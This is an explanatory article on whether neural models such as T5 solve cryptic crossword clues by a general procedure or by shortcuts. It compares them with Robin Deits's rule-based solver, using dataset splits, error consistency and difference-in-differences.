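# General Procedure or Shortcut? Testing Neural Models Against Hand-Built Solvers on the Same Task

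## What a benchmark score can show about how a problem was solved

A benchmark is a set of problems with known answers, used to score AI systems. The score counts right answers but doesn't show how a system reached them, so two systems that work in quite different ways can get the same score. *Cryptonite* (Efrat, Shaham and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar result for two systems. A neural network trained on 470,803 clues from British cryptic crosswords solved about 8% of the clues in a separate test set. A program that had learned nothing from those clues did about as well. In *The Linguistics of Puzzles*, the robotics researcher Robin Deits describes building it from a formal grammar of cryptic clues, a parser that applies the grammar, and the lexical database WordNet for the meanings of words.

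Deits's program is a hand-built solver, meaning that a person wrote its rules instead of having a computer learn them from the benchmark's examples. Anyone can read those rules and follow what the program does with a clue, but nobody can read a method off the network's 770 million numerical parameters in that way. The two scores cannot show whether the network learned something like Deits's rules from its examples or reached the same 8% by another route. Higher scores would not settle this either. In *Darmok*, Chatterjee (2026) had the language model GPT-6 Astra attempt seven championship cryptic crosswords three times each, and it completed all 21 runs without an error, but that perfect score does not show how the model solved them.

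### The parts of a cryptic clue

A cryptic clue gives its answer twice, once by a definition and once by wordplay, which builds the answer by operations on letters and words. Efrat and colleagues take this clue apart:

> One doesn't like shifting earth (5)

The clue "One doesn't like shifting earth (5)" seems to describe somebody who dislikes moving soil, or perhaps earthquakes. Crossword solvers call this the surface reading, and the setter intends it to mislead. The solver first has to find where the clue divides into definition and wordplay, because punctuation doesn't show it. Here the definition is "One doesn't like" and the wordplay is "shifting earth". The word "shifting" is an indicator, a word that hints at the operation to perform, in this case an anagram. The number in brackets, called the enumeration, gives the length of the answer and matches the five letters of "earth". Those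 letters can be rearranged to spell HATER, which fits the definition.

They also spell HEART. The wordplay narrows the field to a few strings of letters, and the definition picks out the right one. An ordinary crossword clue lacks this double check. Efrat and colleagues give the example "A Sesame Street character (4)", which could be ELMO or BERT. A solver can decide between them only with crossing letters, the letters already known from other answers in the grid. In a cryptic clue, according to *A Reasoning-Based Approach to Cryptic Crossword Clue Solving*, the wordplay "proves" the answer, so a person can be confident of it before solving any other clue.

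Besides anagrams, Chatterjee lists many other operations, including reversals, deletions, words that sound alike and words placed inside other words, and a setter can nest one operation in another. The definition is nearly always at the start or end of the clue. A few clues don't follow this pattern. Efrat and colleagues show one in which the whole text points to the answer and can't be divided into definition and wordplay.

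### Why an ordinary test set cannot expose a shortcut

A general procedure is a method that works across a whole class of problems, including instances unlike those seen in training. A network that had learned to divide clues, spot indicators and rearrange letters would have one. Efrat and colleagues meant much the same thing when they asked whether a model had learned a "general process" for solving cryptic clues.

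The alternative to a general procedure is a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. A decision rule is any mapping from inputs to outputs. A shortcut usually works because of an artefact, an accidental regularity in a dataset that lets a system predict answers without doing the intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) includes this origin in its definition of a shortcut. In the comparisons that follow, a shortcut is a decision rule that a model uses to score well on a given test set but that fails once the dataset's artefacts are removed.

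Crossword setters often reuse answers, and many clues to the same answer paraphrase one another. A model could therefore remember an old clue and copy its answer without doing any wordplay. Efrat and colleagues prevented this by keeping every test answer out of the training set, but other shortcuts may still exist.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the general problem with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the objects by position instead of shape.

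At least three rules fit the original pictures. A system could go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three would pass a test drawn from the same source as the training pictures. The reason is simple once one asks what such a test measures. Suppose that training and test examples both come from a single distribution *D*, as they do when researchers divide one collection at random. For a decision rule *f*, the test score then estimates one quantity:

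P(*f*(*x*) = *y*), for a problem *x* with correct answer *y* drawn from *D*

Two rules that agree on nearly everything *D* produces will have nearly the same expected score, even if they differ on other inputs. A bigger test set only estimates that score more precisely. To tell the rules apart, an experimenter has to go outside *D* and choose inputs on which they disagree. The position rule fails when the objects are moved, and the pixel counter fails when their sizes are randomised, but the rule based on shape still works after both changes.

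Outside the toy case, researchers often discover a shortcut by accident. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing one wants to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as general capabilities.

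### How different processes produce the same answers

People easily assume that a system that performs as we do also works as we do. Geirhos and colleagues call this the same strategy assumption. They illustrate it with laboratory rats that seemed to tell apart the colours of a maze's walls, despite having poor colour vision, but were in fact smelling the paint. Adapting a maxim from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, they conclude that a system should not be credited with a higher ability when a shortcut adequately explains its result. The maxim sets the burden of proof but gives no evidence that any particular model took a shortcut, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that neural networks can acquire high-level abilities.

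In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an extreme example to argue against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types to it. Two parties can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers going through them all and storing in a machine only those in which one party's contributions are sensible. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

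Block's machine converses well, but only by matching strings. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends in part on what produces it.

Block considered the objection that such a machine could not be built because it would need 10<sup>1500</sup> strings (100 sentences with 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful choices for each), more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that his argument needs only a logically possible machine. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami rejected the argument itself, maintaining that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence.

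Much of this dispute does not apply to benchmarks, because they are small. Storing every conversation is physically infeasible, but storing half a million crossword clues with their answers is easy. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12, which does not contain the answer to 13 × 12. A lookup table therefore differs from a general procedure in its behaviour as well as in its workings, provided that it is tested on a case outside the table. The paper cautions that success on new cases does not strictly prove that a model has a richer process than lookup, though it can make the lookup explanation very implausible.

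*Decrypting Cryptic Crosswords* (2021) used a different collection of clues and included a version of Block's machine, a program that finds the most similar clue in the training set and returns its answer. When clues were divided at random between training and test, this lookup scored 6.1% and the hand-built solver scored 7.3%, so the scores alone could make the two programs seem nearly equal. The lookup's score fell to 0.0% under a stricter division, in which no test answer began with the same two letters as any training answer.

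### Whose intelligence a hand-written program displays

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that solving a task with rules, rather than by copying stored answers, does not show that a system reasons. An engineer could study one task from an IQ test, work out how to solve it and write the solution as a program. The program might score perfectly, but nobody would expect it to handle a different task, and the only intelligence involved would be the engineer's. The engineer could repeat this process on countless new problems, whereas the program is the fixed result of doing it once. Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof.

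The second, less familiar half of the argument concerns learning systems. Chollet holds that developers can raise a system's skill at a known task by writing prior knowledge into the program or by supplying more training data. A table that matches each new input to the nearest stored one can master any task for which its makers can generate unlimited examples, but it will generalise only as far as the matching allows. Chollet treats the ability to generalise as separate from both prior knowledge and training data.

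The two crossword systems of 2021 were built from almost entirely different ingredients. Deits supplied one with rules and no training clues, while the other, a neural network, had nearly half a million clues and no crossword rules. Their equal scores are therefore no reason to call them equally intelligent, or even equally general. The same concern shapes *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. A harness, a program built around a model to supply tools and strategies, took the model Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The benchmark's official rankings exclude such harnesses to avoid measuring their designers' ingenuity.

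Hand-written programs can do more than replay their authors' thoughts. Block faced a similar objection, that on his reasoning the intelligence of any designed machine belongs to its designers. He replied that a machine with general principles of learning and problem solving built in would have intelligence of its own, while his string-searcher has none because people thought of each reply in advance. A crossword solver with a grammar falls between these cases. It gets from "earth" to HATER by applying an anagram rule that works on other words too, and nobody wrote a rule for that pair. So it can have a general procedure for the clues its rules cover while giving no evidence of intelligence. Comparisons between neural models and hand-built solvers are mainly evidence about procedure, not intelligence.

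### Three uses of a hand-built solver

A hand-built solver is valuable in an experiment because its method is known. Researchers can use it as a yardstick, a control and a specification.

A benchmark score means little by itself, but comparing it with a hand-built solver's score helps to interpret it. A score of 8% is very poor compared with that of top human experts, who solve even very hard clues with almost 100% accuracy, but it is about what a solver achieves with explicit rules and a dictionary. A network that scores below the solver has failed to match what one person could write down. One that scores far above it has found something the rules lack, but the comparison doesn't show whether that is a better procedure or an artefact.

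The hand-built solver helps as a control because it never reads the training set and so cannot memorise it. Suppose that researchers change which clues go into training and which into the test, and the network's score collapses. If the new test clues are simply harder, the hand-built solver's score should fall too. If its score holds steady, harder clues are an unlikely explanation, and the cause is more likely to be what the network learned from its training examples. Chollet's argument implies a limit to this control, since the solver's author may have studied many clues and built that knowledge into the program.

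The rules also specify which changes to a problem should matter. Geirhos and colleagues observe that people can seldom formalise the intended solution to a complex task. Cryptic clues are a partial exception, because setters follow conventions that a programmer can write down. In the earlier clue for HATER, replacing "earth" with "soil" barely changes the surface reading, but the clue no longer works because the letters of "soil" cannot make HATER. Replacing "earth" with "heart" turns the surface reading to nonsense but leaves the answer the same. The first swap should affect a system that follows the wordplay, and the second should not. A system that relies on the general meaning of the words may well do the reverse. Researchers can write down these expectations before they run a model, so they do not have to decide afterwards which failures count.

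All this applies only to clues that the solver's rules cover. The grammar in Deits's solver had no entry for homophones, for example, so on a clue that depends on the sound of a word, the program is not a fair basis for comparison and can't be used to predict what effect a change should have.

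## How a hand-built crossword solver works, and what an equal score means

Programmers tried to reduce cryptic clues to rules long before anyone trained a neural network on them. P. W. Williams and D. Woodhead attempted a formal language for clues in 1979, but it often couldn't handle the wording of real clues, according to *Proving that Cryptic Crossword Clue Answers are Correct* (Andrews and Witteveen, 2024). Robin Deits's more flexible solver proposes many readings of a clue, gives each a probability, and looks for one whose wordplay leads to a word that fits the definition.

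Deits released an older version in Python and a newer one in Julia. Efrat and colleagues tested the Julia version, and *Decrypting Cryptic Crosswords* reports on the Python one. A limitation found in one version may not apply to the other.

### From a clue to an answer

Deits explains the method with an easy clue:

> Initially babies are naked (4)

The user enters the clue and the length of the answer. In the Python version, the length is required and crossing letters are optional, according to the instructions reproduced in the software directory Ecosyste.ms.

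The program then gives every word in the clue a role. It does this with a formal grammar, a set of rules for building larger units out of smaller ones. Four simplified rules are enough for this clue:

- A clue can consist of wordplay followed by a definition.
- Wordplay can consist of two parts whose letters join up.
- A part can be an indicator, such as "initially", followed by the word it operates on.
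- A part can also be a word from the clue, used as it stands.

One complete assignment of roles under such rules is a parse. In a probabilistic grammar each rule *r* has a probability *p*(*r*), and the probability of a parse is the product over the rules it uses:

P(parse) = *p*(*r*<sub>1</sub>) × *p*(*r*<sub>2</sub>) × … × *p*(*r*<sub>k</sub>)

A parse ranks low if it relies on a rare construction or on many constructions at once. Deits wrote the grammar by hand and took the Python version's lists of indicator words from two puzzle websites.

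Without a grammar, the search would be impractical. A four-word clue allows six ways to split a definition off one end, and an eight-word clue, about the average length in Cryptonite, allows 14. If the definition in an eight-word clue is a single word, the other seven words can be grouped into phrases in 64 ways, even before the solver assigns any phrase a role. Deits estimates that trying every meaning of every word in every combination would produce billions of possibilities, most of them nonsense.

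In the parse that works, "naked" is the definition and "initially" is an instruction to take the first letter of "babies". The program uses string operations to take the B and join it to "are", which gives BARE, a word with the required four letters. A solver cannot rule out in advance that "Initially" is the definition, because setters sometimes use "naked" as an instruction to strip a word of its outer letters.

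Finally, the program compares each candidate with the definition in its parse. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms and links the sets by relations such as "is a kind of", so a program can use them to measure how close two meanings are. For BARE and "naked", the Python version reports a match of 100%. It also prints the parse in plain English, naming the indicator, the pieces and the definition, so a person can check whether the program parsed the clue correctly when it got the answer right.

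A harder sample clue in the instructions is "Lees horse galloping to dangerous coasts (3,6)". The program rearranges "horse" into HORES, joins it to LEES and offers LEE SHORES with a match of 90%. The user had helped by supplying two crossing letters and marking "dangerous coasts" as a phrase. Andrews and Witteveen describe the method as brute force.

### Clues outside the rules

According to *Decrypting Cryptic Crosswords*, the Python version does not handle two common types of clue. One is the charade, which joins pieces that the clue describes separately. In "arrived with an artist, to get optical device (6)", for example, CAME ("arrived") and RA (a member of the Royal Academy, hence "artist") make CAMERA. In the sample outputs, the program joins pieces whose letters come from words in the clue, such as B and ARE, so the gap probably concerns pieces like CAME that it has to find by meaning.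 The other type is the double definition, which has no wordplay and defines the answer twice, as in "Second parasite (4)", where both words can mean TICK.

The Julia version has no rule for homophone clues such as "Group of musicians prohibited on the radio (4)", where the answer, BAND, sounds like "banned". Efrat and colleagues report that it also has no rule for answers spelled out by regularly spaced letters in the clue.

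Definitions of more than one word are hard for the solver even when the wordplay is simple, because WordNet has entries for words and set phrases, but setters make up definitions freely. To choose between HATER and HEART, for example, the solver has to compare each with "One doesn't like", which isn't the kind of phrase WordNet lists. The solver can also fail when a clue has too many parses to check in time, since the tests in *Decrypting Cryptic Crosswords* stopped it after 120 seconds.

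The solver's score is therefore a lower bound on what rule-based methods can achieve. Somebody could add a rule for double definitions or a better thesaurus without changing the basic approach. In *solving cryptic crossword clues by computer*, the programmer William Tunstall-Pedoe describes a much more capable system, first sold as a Windows program in 1996 and later rebuilt for a smartphone app called Crossword Genius. It explains its answers in much the same way as Deits's solver, and its developer says it solves a "significant majority" of the cryptic clues in a serious British broadsheet such as *The Daily Telegraph*, one of the two newspapers from which Cryptonite takes its clues. This is a developer's description of a commercial product, without a percentage or a test set, and the rebuilt version may not rely on rules alone. But it gives good reason to doubt that 8.58% is close to the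 best that hand-written rules can do.

### The scores on Cryptonite

The neural network in the comparison was T5-Large, a general-purpose language model that takes in one piece of text and produces another. It had already been trained on a large body of ordinary text, so it started with some prior knowledge, as a program with WordNet did. Efrat and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Cryptonite's clues and answers until its accuracy on a separate validation set stopped improving. Both systems then attempted the same 26,157 test clues, and an answer counted only if it matched the published one exactly.

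| Test clues | Number | Deits's solver | T5-Large |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 26,157 | 8.58% | 7.64% |
| Beginners' clues | 2,081 | 13.50% | 12.83% |
| Harder clues | 4,653 | 5.78% | 3.40% |

The beginners' clues come from the *Times Quick Cryptic*, which began in March 2014. The harder ones come from other *Times* puzzles published since then. The remaining clues, including all those from the *Telegraph*, belong to neither group.

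The solver got about 2,244 clues right and T5 about 1,998, a lead of 0.94 percentage points. If each clue were an independent trial, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* clues would be √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.17 points for the solver and 0.16 for T5. If the two scores were also independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.24 points. The solver's lead is nearly four times as large, so under these assumptions luck would be an unlikely explanation.

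However, the clues are not independent. The test set has only 4,538 different answers, nearly six clues to each, and clues to the same answer can be almost identical. Cryptonite includes both "animal in forest, a grizzly" and "animal in forest, a gazelle", each of which hides STAG across its last words. A system that solves one will probably solve the other. In the worst case, a system solves either all the clues to an answer or none of them, and the test is equivalent to only about 4,538 independent trials. The standard error of the difference then rises to about 0.57 points. The lead is only 1.6 times that, so it could well be due to chance. The actual standard error lies between this worst-case figure and the one calculated for independent clues.

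Sampling error also doesn't account for differences in training. *Decrypting Cryptic Crosswords* reports a replication in which T5 scored 10.9%, which would put the network ahead of the hand-built solver. These results suggest that the two approaches did about equally well overall and that their order means little.

The solver led by 14 on the beginners' clues, which is well within sampling error. On the harder clues it led by 111, which is more than five times the standard error if the clues are independent, and still more than twice the standard error if that error grows as much as in the worst case above. So the solver probably did beat this particular network on harder clues.

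### Coverage and accuracy within it

A score of 8.58% can describe very different programs. Coverage is the share of problems whose type a solver's rules can express at all. If the solver gets almost nothing right outside its coverage, then

accuracy = coverage × accuracy on covered clues

If the rules covered 20% of the test clues, the solver would have to be right on 43% of those to score 8.58%, which would make it a decent method for a narrow class of clues. If they covered 80%, it would be right on only 11% of those. It would then have rules for most clues but would usually fail to reach the right answer, perhaps because an indicator was missing from its lists or because WordNet ranked the wrong candidate first. Those failures lower accuracy, not coverage, since the grammar can express the type of clue.

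The distinction affects how to improve each program, since more rules would help the first and a better thesaurus would help the second. It also affects the comparison with T5. If the rules covered 20% of clues and T5's successes were spread evenly over all types, the solver would beat T5 by 43% to 7.64% on covered clues. It would score close to nothing on the rest, and the totals in the table would be the same.

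Nobody has published the solver's coverage on Cryptonite, because its clues aren't labelled by type of wordplay. Measuring it would take a sample of hand-labelled clues. *What Makes Cryptic Crosswords Challenging for LLMs?* (2024) uses a small dataset of this kind. With such labels, researchers could also find out why the solver does worse on harder clues. Setters of hard puzzles may use more types of wordplay that the grammar lacks, or the same types with more obscure words.

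### What two low scores leave open

The few T5 answers that Efrat and colleagues print suggest that T5 works differently from the solver. For "Travel free heading for Eastbourne (4)", the answer is RIDE, made of RID ("free") and the first letter of "Eastbourne". T5 answered TRIP, which fits "travel" and has four letters but doesn't follow from the wordplay. For "Performing insect begged for food (4,8)", the letters of "insect begged" rearrange to EGGS BENEDICT. T5 answered BEEF WELLINGTON, which is a food but is too long. Deits's solver might also have failed on this clue, but not in this way, because an anagram rule only rearranges the letters it is given.

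T5 also solved clues of types that the solver's developers and testers list as missing, including those for BAND and TICK. The definition "group of musicians" and a length of four are enough to suggest BAND, so T5 need not have worked out how "banned" sounds. The definition and length may also have been enough for ADMINISTRATES, an anagram of "distant armies" that means "is in control of". T5 handles text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, and Efrat and colleagues note that this may deprive it of information that wordplay requires. These few examples can't establish how often T5 answered from the definition and length alone, but they show why T5 and the solver may reach right answers in very different ways.

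The scores give some further evidence that the solver and T5 don't solve the same clues. If they did, their accuracy would fall by the same factor between the beginners' clues and the harder ones, but the solver's falls by a factor of 2.3 and T5's by a factor of 3.8.

None of this shows that T5 took a shortcut. A shortcut has to score well on a test set before anyone can ask whether it would still succeed on different data, and T5 got more than 92% of these clues wrong. Deits's solver got more than 91% wrong because its general procedure is incomplete. It never read the training clues, so it cannot have exploited regularities in them. T5's low score is compatible with three explanations. It may also have learned an incomplete general procedure, such as one that handles a few easy kinds of wordplay. It may have guessed from the definition and the answer's length, which ignores half the clue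 but doesn't depend on an accident of this dataset, because nearly every cryptic clue contains a definition. Or it may have relied on some artefact that remained after the researchers had kept test answers out of training.

### Whether both systems solve the same clues

Efrat and colleagues report only each system's total. The most useful missing number is the share of test clues that both systems solved. Given the totals, that share could be anywhere from zero to 7.64%. At 7.64%, the solver would have solved every clue that T5 solved.

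Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, propose a measure for this purpose, which they call error consistency. It records only whether each system was right or wrong on each problem. The observed agreement, *c*<sub>obs</sub>, is the share of problems on which both were right or both were wrong. Two systems with accuracies *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> that succeed independently of each other would agree by chance on a share

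*c*<sub>exp</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be. This is a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

It equals 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

The correction matters a great deal for crosswords. With accuracies of 8.58% and 7.64%, two unrelated systems would both solve only 0.66% of the clues, but they would agree on 85.1%, because both fail on nearly everything. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that both systems solved 3% of the clues. The solver alone would then have solved 5.58% and T5 alone 4.64%, which leaves 86.78% that neither solved. The calculation is

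*c*<sub>obs</sub> = 0.0300 + 0.8678 = 0.8978

κ = (0.8978 − 0.8509) / (1 − 0.8509) ≈ 0.31

The next table repeats this for other overlaps. All the overlaps are invented, and only the two accuracies behind them are real.

| Hypothetical share solved by both | Number of clues | Agreement | κ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0 | 83.8% | −0.09 |
| 0.66% (chance) | 171 | 85.1% | 0.00 |
| 3% | 785 | 89.8% | 0.31 |
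| 7.64% (maximum) | 1,998 | 99.1% | 0.94 |

The published scores are thus consistent with almost any overlap between the clues the two systems solve, from none to nearly all.

Geirhos and colleagues had data for individual images, so they could use the measure to compare image-recognition networks with people. One of the networks was CORnet-S, which its developers had called the best current model of a visual pathway in the primate brain. One experiment used 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Human observers had an average κ of 0.331 with one another, but only 0.066 with CORnet-S and 0.068 with ResNet-50, a standard network not designed to resemble a brain. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 made much the same mistakes as each other, with a κ of 0.711.

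A high κ would still not prove that two systems use the same method. Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies, and give the example of two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always produce the same output by different steps. In crosswords, κ can also be high because some clues are easier than others. In a hypothetical test with the same overall scores as before, each system solves 70% of the easiest tenth of the clues, and the two succeed independently within that tenth and within the rest. Their correct answers would overlap on about 4.9% of all clues and κ would be about 0.57, even if the systems had nothing in common except doing better on easy clues. Researchers would therefore do better to calculate κ separately for each type and difficulty of clue.

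*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ as a rate of copying. When two systems are equally accurate, κ is the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other to match their observed agreement, if it responded independently the rest of the time. In the invented case, it is as if T5 had copied the solver's success or failure on about 30% of clues. The copying is only a statistical model, since T5 never saw the solver's results.

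They also show that κ is unstable when a system gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, as both crossword systems did. Cryptonite is large enough to make up for this. On all 26,157 clues, the 95% confidence interval around a κ of 0.31 would be roughly ±0.02 if the clues were independent. On a sample of 200 it would be about ±0.22, which is too wide to conclude much from. Klein and colleagues obtain such intervals by bootstrapping. They draw many random samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculate κ each time. For Cryptonite it would be safer to draw answers instead of clues, so that all the clues for an answer such as STAG stay together.

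They also recommend a test set on which the reference system is right exactly half the time. κ then equals the copied share, whatever the other system's accuracy. An experimenter could build such a set here by combining the 2,244 or so clues that Deits's solver got right with an equal number chosen at random from those it got wrong, and run any network on it.

Error consistency ignores which wrong answers the systems gave, even though most answers on a task like this are wrong. Two systems can give the same right answer simply because it is right. If both answered TRIP when the answer was RIDE, there would have to be another reason, and with tens of thousands of possible answers, it would seldom be coincidence. Comparing the solver's wrong answers with T5's would take little more work than comparing which clues each got right or wrong.

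## Changing which answers appear in training

When Efrat and colleagues split the Cryptonite clues so that no test answer appeared in training, T5-Large solved 7.64% of the test clues. When they split the same clues at random, it solved 56.16%. Deits's hand-built solver scored 8.58% on the first test and 8.43% on the second.

### Why clues to the same answer resemble one another

A setter writing a clue for MEDITATE has only a few good ways to break up the word. One is to put EDIT inside MATE, as two Cryptonite clues do, "think to make changes in partner" and "contemplate change in partner". Efrat and colleagues list several such pairs. "Flat race maybe failing to finish" and "flat race possibly unfinished" both remove the last letter of EVENT to get EVEN, which means "flat". In each pair, the random split put one clue in the training set and the other in the test set.

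A model that has trained on one clue of a pair can simply copy its answer to the other. Random division makes this possible for most answers that occur more than once. If the training set holds a share *q* of all clues and an answer has *n* clues, the chance that a test clue has no partner in training is about

(1 − *q*)<sup>*n* − 1</sup>

Cryptonite's training set holds 90% of the clues. At that share, if a test clue's answer has six clues in total, about the average, the chance that none of the other five is in the training set is one in 100,000. Only answers that setters rarely use are likely to be new to the model.

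### Three ways to divide the clues

A random split assigns clues to the training and test sets by chance, so the same answer can occur in both. An answer-disjoint split puts all the clues to an answer in the same set. Cryptonite's standard split is answer-disjoint, and T5 scored 7.64% on it.

Rozner, Potts and Mahowald proposed a stricter split in *Decrypting Cryptic Crosswords*. An answer-disjoint split treats ABDICATE and ABDICATES as different answers, so a model can train on one and use what it memorized to solve the other. Their word-initial disjoint split puts all answers that begin with the same two letters in the same set. This keeps ABDICATE with ABDICATES, because English inflections usually change the end of a word. The rule is crude, since it also groups ABDICATE with the unrelated ABACUS and can separate LIKE from UNLIKE.

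### The hand-built solver as a control

T5's higher score on the random split could in principle mean that the clues in that test were easier. Deits's solver, which trains on no clues, serves as the control, and its score barely changed. One can subtract its change from T5's, a calculation that economists call a difference in differences:

effect = (T5<sub>random</sub> − T5<sub>disjoint</sub>) − (rules<sub>random</sub> − rules<sub>disjoint</sub>)

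= (56.16 − 7.64) − (8.43 − 8.58)

= 48.52 + 0.15 = 48.67 percentage points

The calculation assumes that, without help from shared answers, T5's score would have changed by the same number of points as the solver's. This could be false if, for example, the random test contained more easy clues of a type that the solver's rules don't cover, such as homophones. But to explain 48.67 points, nearly half the test would have to become easier for T5 but not for the solver, which is very unlikely when both tests are large samples from the same newspapers. Assuming instead that T5's score would have fallen by the same factor as the solver's, to 7.51%, gives almost the same estimate, 48.65 points.

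The estimate covers everything that T5 gained from training on clues to the test answers, which may include more than copying. For instance, T5 could have learned that MEDITATE contains EDIT and used this on a clue with quite different wording. People who solve many crosswords learn such facts too. These facts help only with words that have come up before, so they don't amount to a general procedure.

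Within the random split, Efrat and colleagues also found that T5 was more likely to solve a test clue if its answer occurred more often in training. The trend was roughly logarithmic, with each doubling of the count adding about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. Copying would produce this pattern, since more training clues for an answer make a close match more likely. However, answers that setters use often may also be easier, perhaps because they are familiar words. The researchers plotted only T5's results. The same plot for Deits's solver would help separate the two explanations, because that solver can benefit from easier words but not from repetition.

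### The Guardian clues

Rozner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 142,380 clues from *The Guardian*, using T5-base, a smaller version of the network. They scored each system on its highest-ranked answer of the correct length. The table shows the percentage of test clues solved. A dash means they reported no result.

| System | Random | Answer-disjoint | Word-initial disjoint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
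| T5-base | 16.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 6.1 | – | 0.0 |
| Deits's solver | 7.3 | – | 7.3 |
| WordNet lookup | 2.6 | – | 2.6 |

On the random split, T5 solved more than twice as many clues as Deits's solver, but on the word-initial disjoint split, the solver solved more than six times as many as T5. A researcher who saw only the random-split results would conclude that T5 was the better crossword solver. The WordNet lookup is a second control, a simple program that looks for synonyms and related words for the first and last words of a clue. Its score, like the solver's, didn't change between the splits, so there is no sign that the stricter split had harder clues.

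T5's random-split score is much lower here than on Cryptonite. The network was smaller, but it also had fewer chances to copy answers from training. *The Guardian*'s answers average only 2.55 clues each, and the training set held 60% of the clues instead of 90%. By the formula above, when a test clue's answer has three clues, there is a 16% chance that neither of the other two is in the training set.

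The nearest-neighbour lookup compares clues by the words they contain, ignoring word order, and copies the answer of the most similar training clue. It can only return answers from the training set, so it scores zero when all the test answers are new. Matching words alone is enough to score 6.1% on the random split.

T5's ten-point lead over the lookup on that split is not good evidence that it uses wordplay. Cryptonite's "beginning assault" and "start of an attack" both lead to ONSET but share no words, so the lookup would not match them. A network that has learned which words have similar meanings could still match them and copy the answer.

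Rozner and colleagues also divided the random test set by whether the answer had occurred in training. T5 solved only 2.8% of the clues whose answers had not. The same trained network produced both this figure and the 16.3%, so the gap can't be due to differences between two training runs. The 2.8% is also close to the 3.2% that T5 scored when trained and tested on the answer-disjoint split.

Mistral 7B, a later and larger network, gave similar results. Sadallah, Kotova and Kochmar (2024, *Are LLMs Good Cryptic Crossword Solvers?*) fine-tuned it on the *Guardian* clues and reported 13.0% on the random split and 1.2% on the word-initial disjoint split. They also made a random split with only one clue per answer, which removes repeated answers but still allows ABDICATE in training and ABDICATES in the test. Mistral scored 8.0% on this split.

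Some of that 8.0% may come from the scoring, which cut each output to the length of the correct answer before marking it. If Mistral had memorized ABDICATES and gave it when the answer was ABDICATE, the output would be marked correct. But the training set was little more than half the size of the one for the ordinary random split, which may have lowered the score.

### Whether disjoint splits are unfair to a trained model

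The drop in T5's score may not be due only to the loss of a shortcut. Setters use some answers much more than others, and it is reasonable for a solver to take this into account. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given a clue is proportional to a product of two terms:

P(answer | clue) ∝ P(clue | answer) × P(answer)

A model can estimate P(answer) from how often each answer occurs in training. This helps on an ordinary newspaper crossword but hurts on a disjoint split, where no test answer appears in training. The word-initial split may hurt more. If all answers beginning with AB are in the test set, T5 never produces one during fine-tuning and may learn to avoid them. It could then fail on ABACUS even if it had solved the wordplay.

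Deits's solver doesn't estimate P(answer) from the training clues, so its score stays the same whether or not the split gives a trained model false expectations. The 48.67 points could therefore include some harm from those expectations as well as the lost benefit of shared answers.

Rozner and colleagues ran two experiments that bear on the objection. In the first, they trained T5 to repeat its input and tested it on a disjoint split. It scored 100%, so it can produce answers that it never had to produce in fine-tuning. This rules out the strongest form of the objection, that T5 cannot produce new answers at all. But in a copying task the input makes the right output obvious, and a moderate bias against new answers could still matter on a clue that leaves some doubt.

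In the second experiment, T5 had to unscramble words, for example turning "etalp" into PETAL. Rozner and colleagues took about 180,000 examples from American crosswords, whose clues are mostly plain definitions, and trained T5 with and without the definition beside the scrambled letters.

| Input | Random | Word-initial disjoint |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scrambled letters | 63.8% | 3.7% |
| Scrambled letters and definition | 79.4% | 12.4% |

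Descrambling is a better test because it requires one of the operations of wordplay, and very few words can usually be made from the letters. A general procedure for rearranging letters would work about equally well on both splits. T5's scores suggest that it had mainly learned to recognise the letters of words it had practised. A bias against unfamiliar answers is unlikely to have cut the score from 63.8% to 3.7% by itself, because the input contained every letter of the answer.

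The bias could still explain part of the fall, since T5 had to begin each test word with a pair of letters that no training answer began with. An answer-disjoint version of the task would help measure this, because it would test new words that begin with letter pairs seen in training. Rozner and colleagues report only the two splits in the table.

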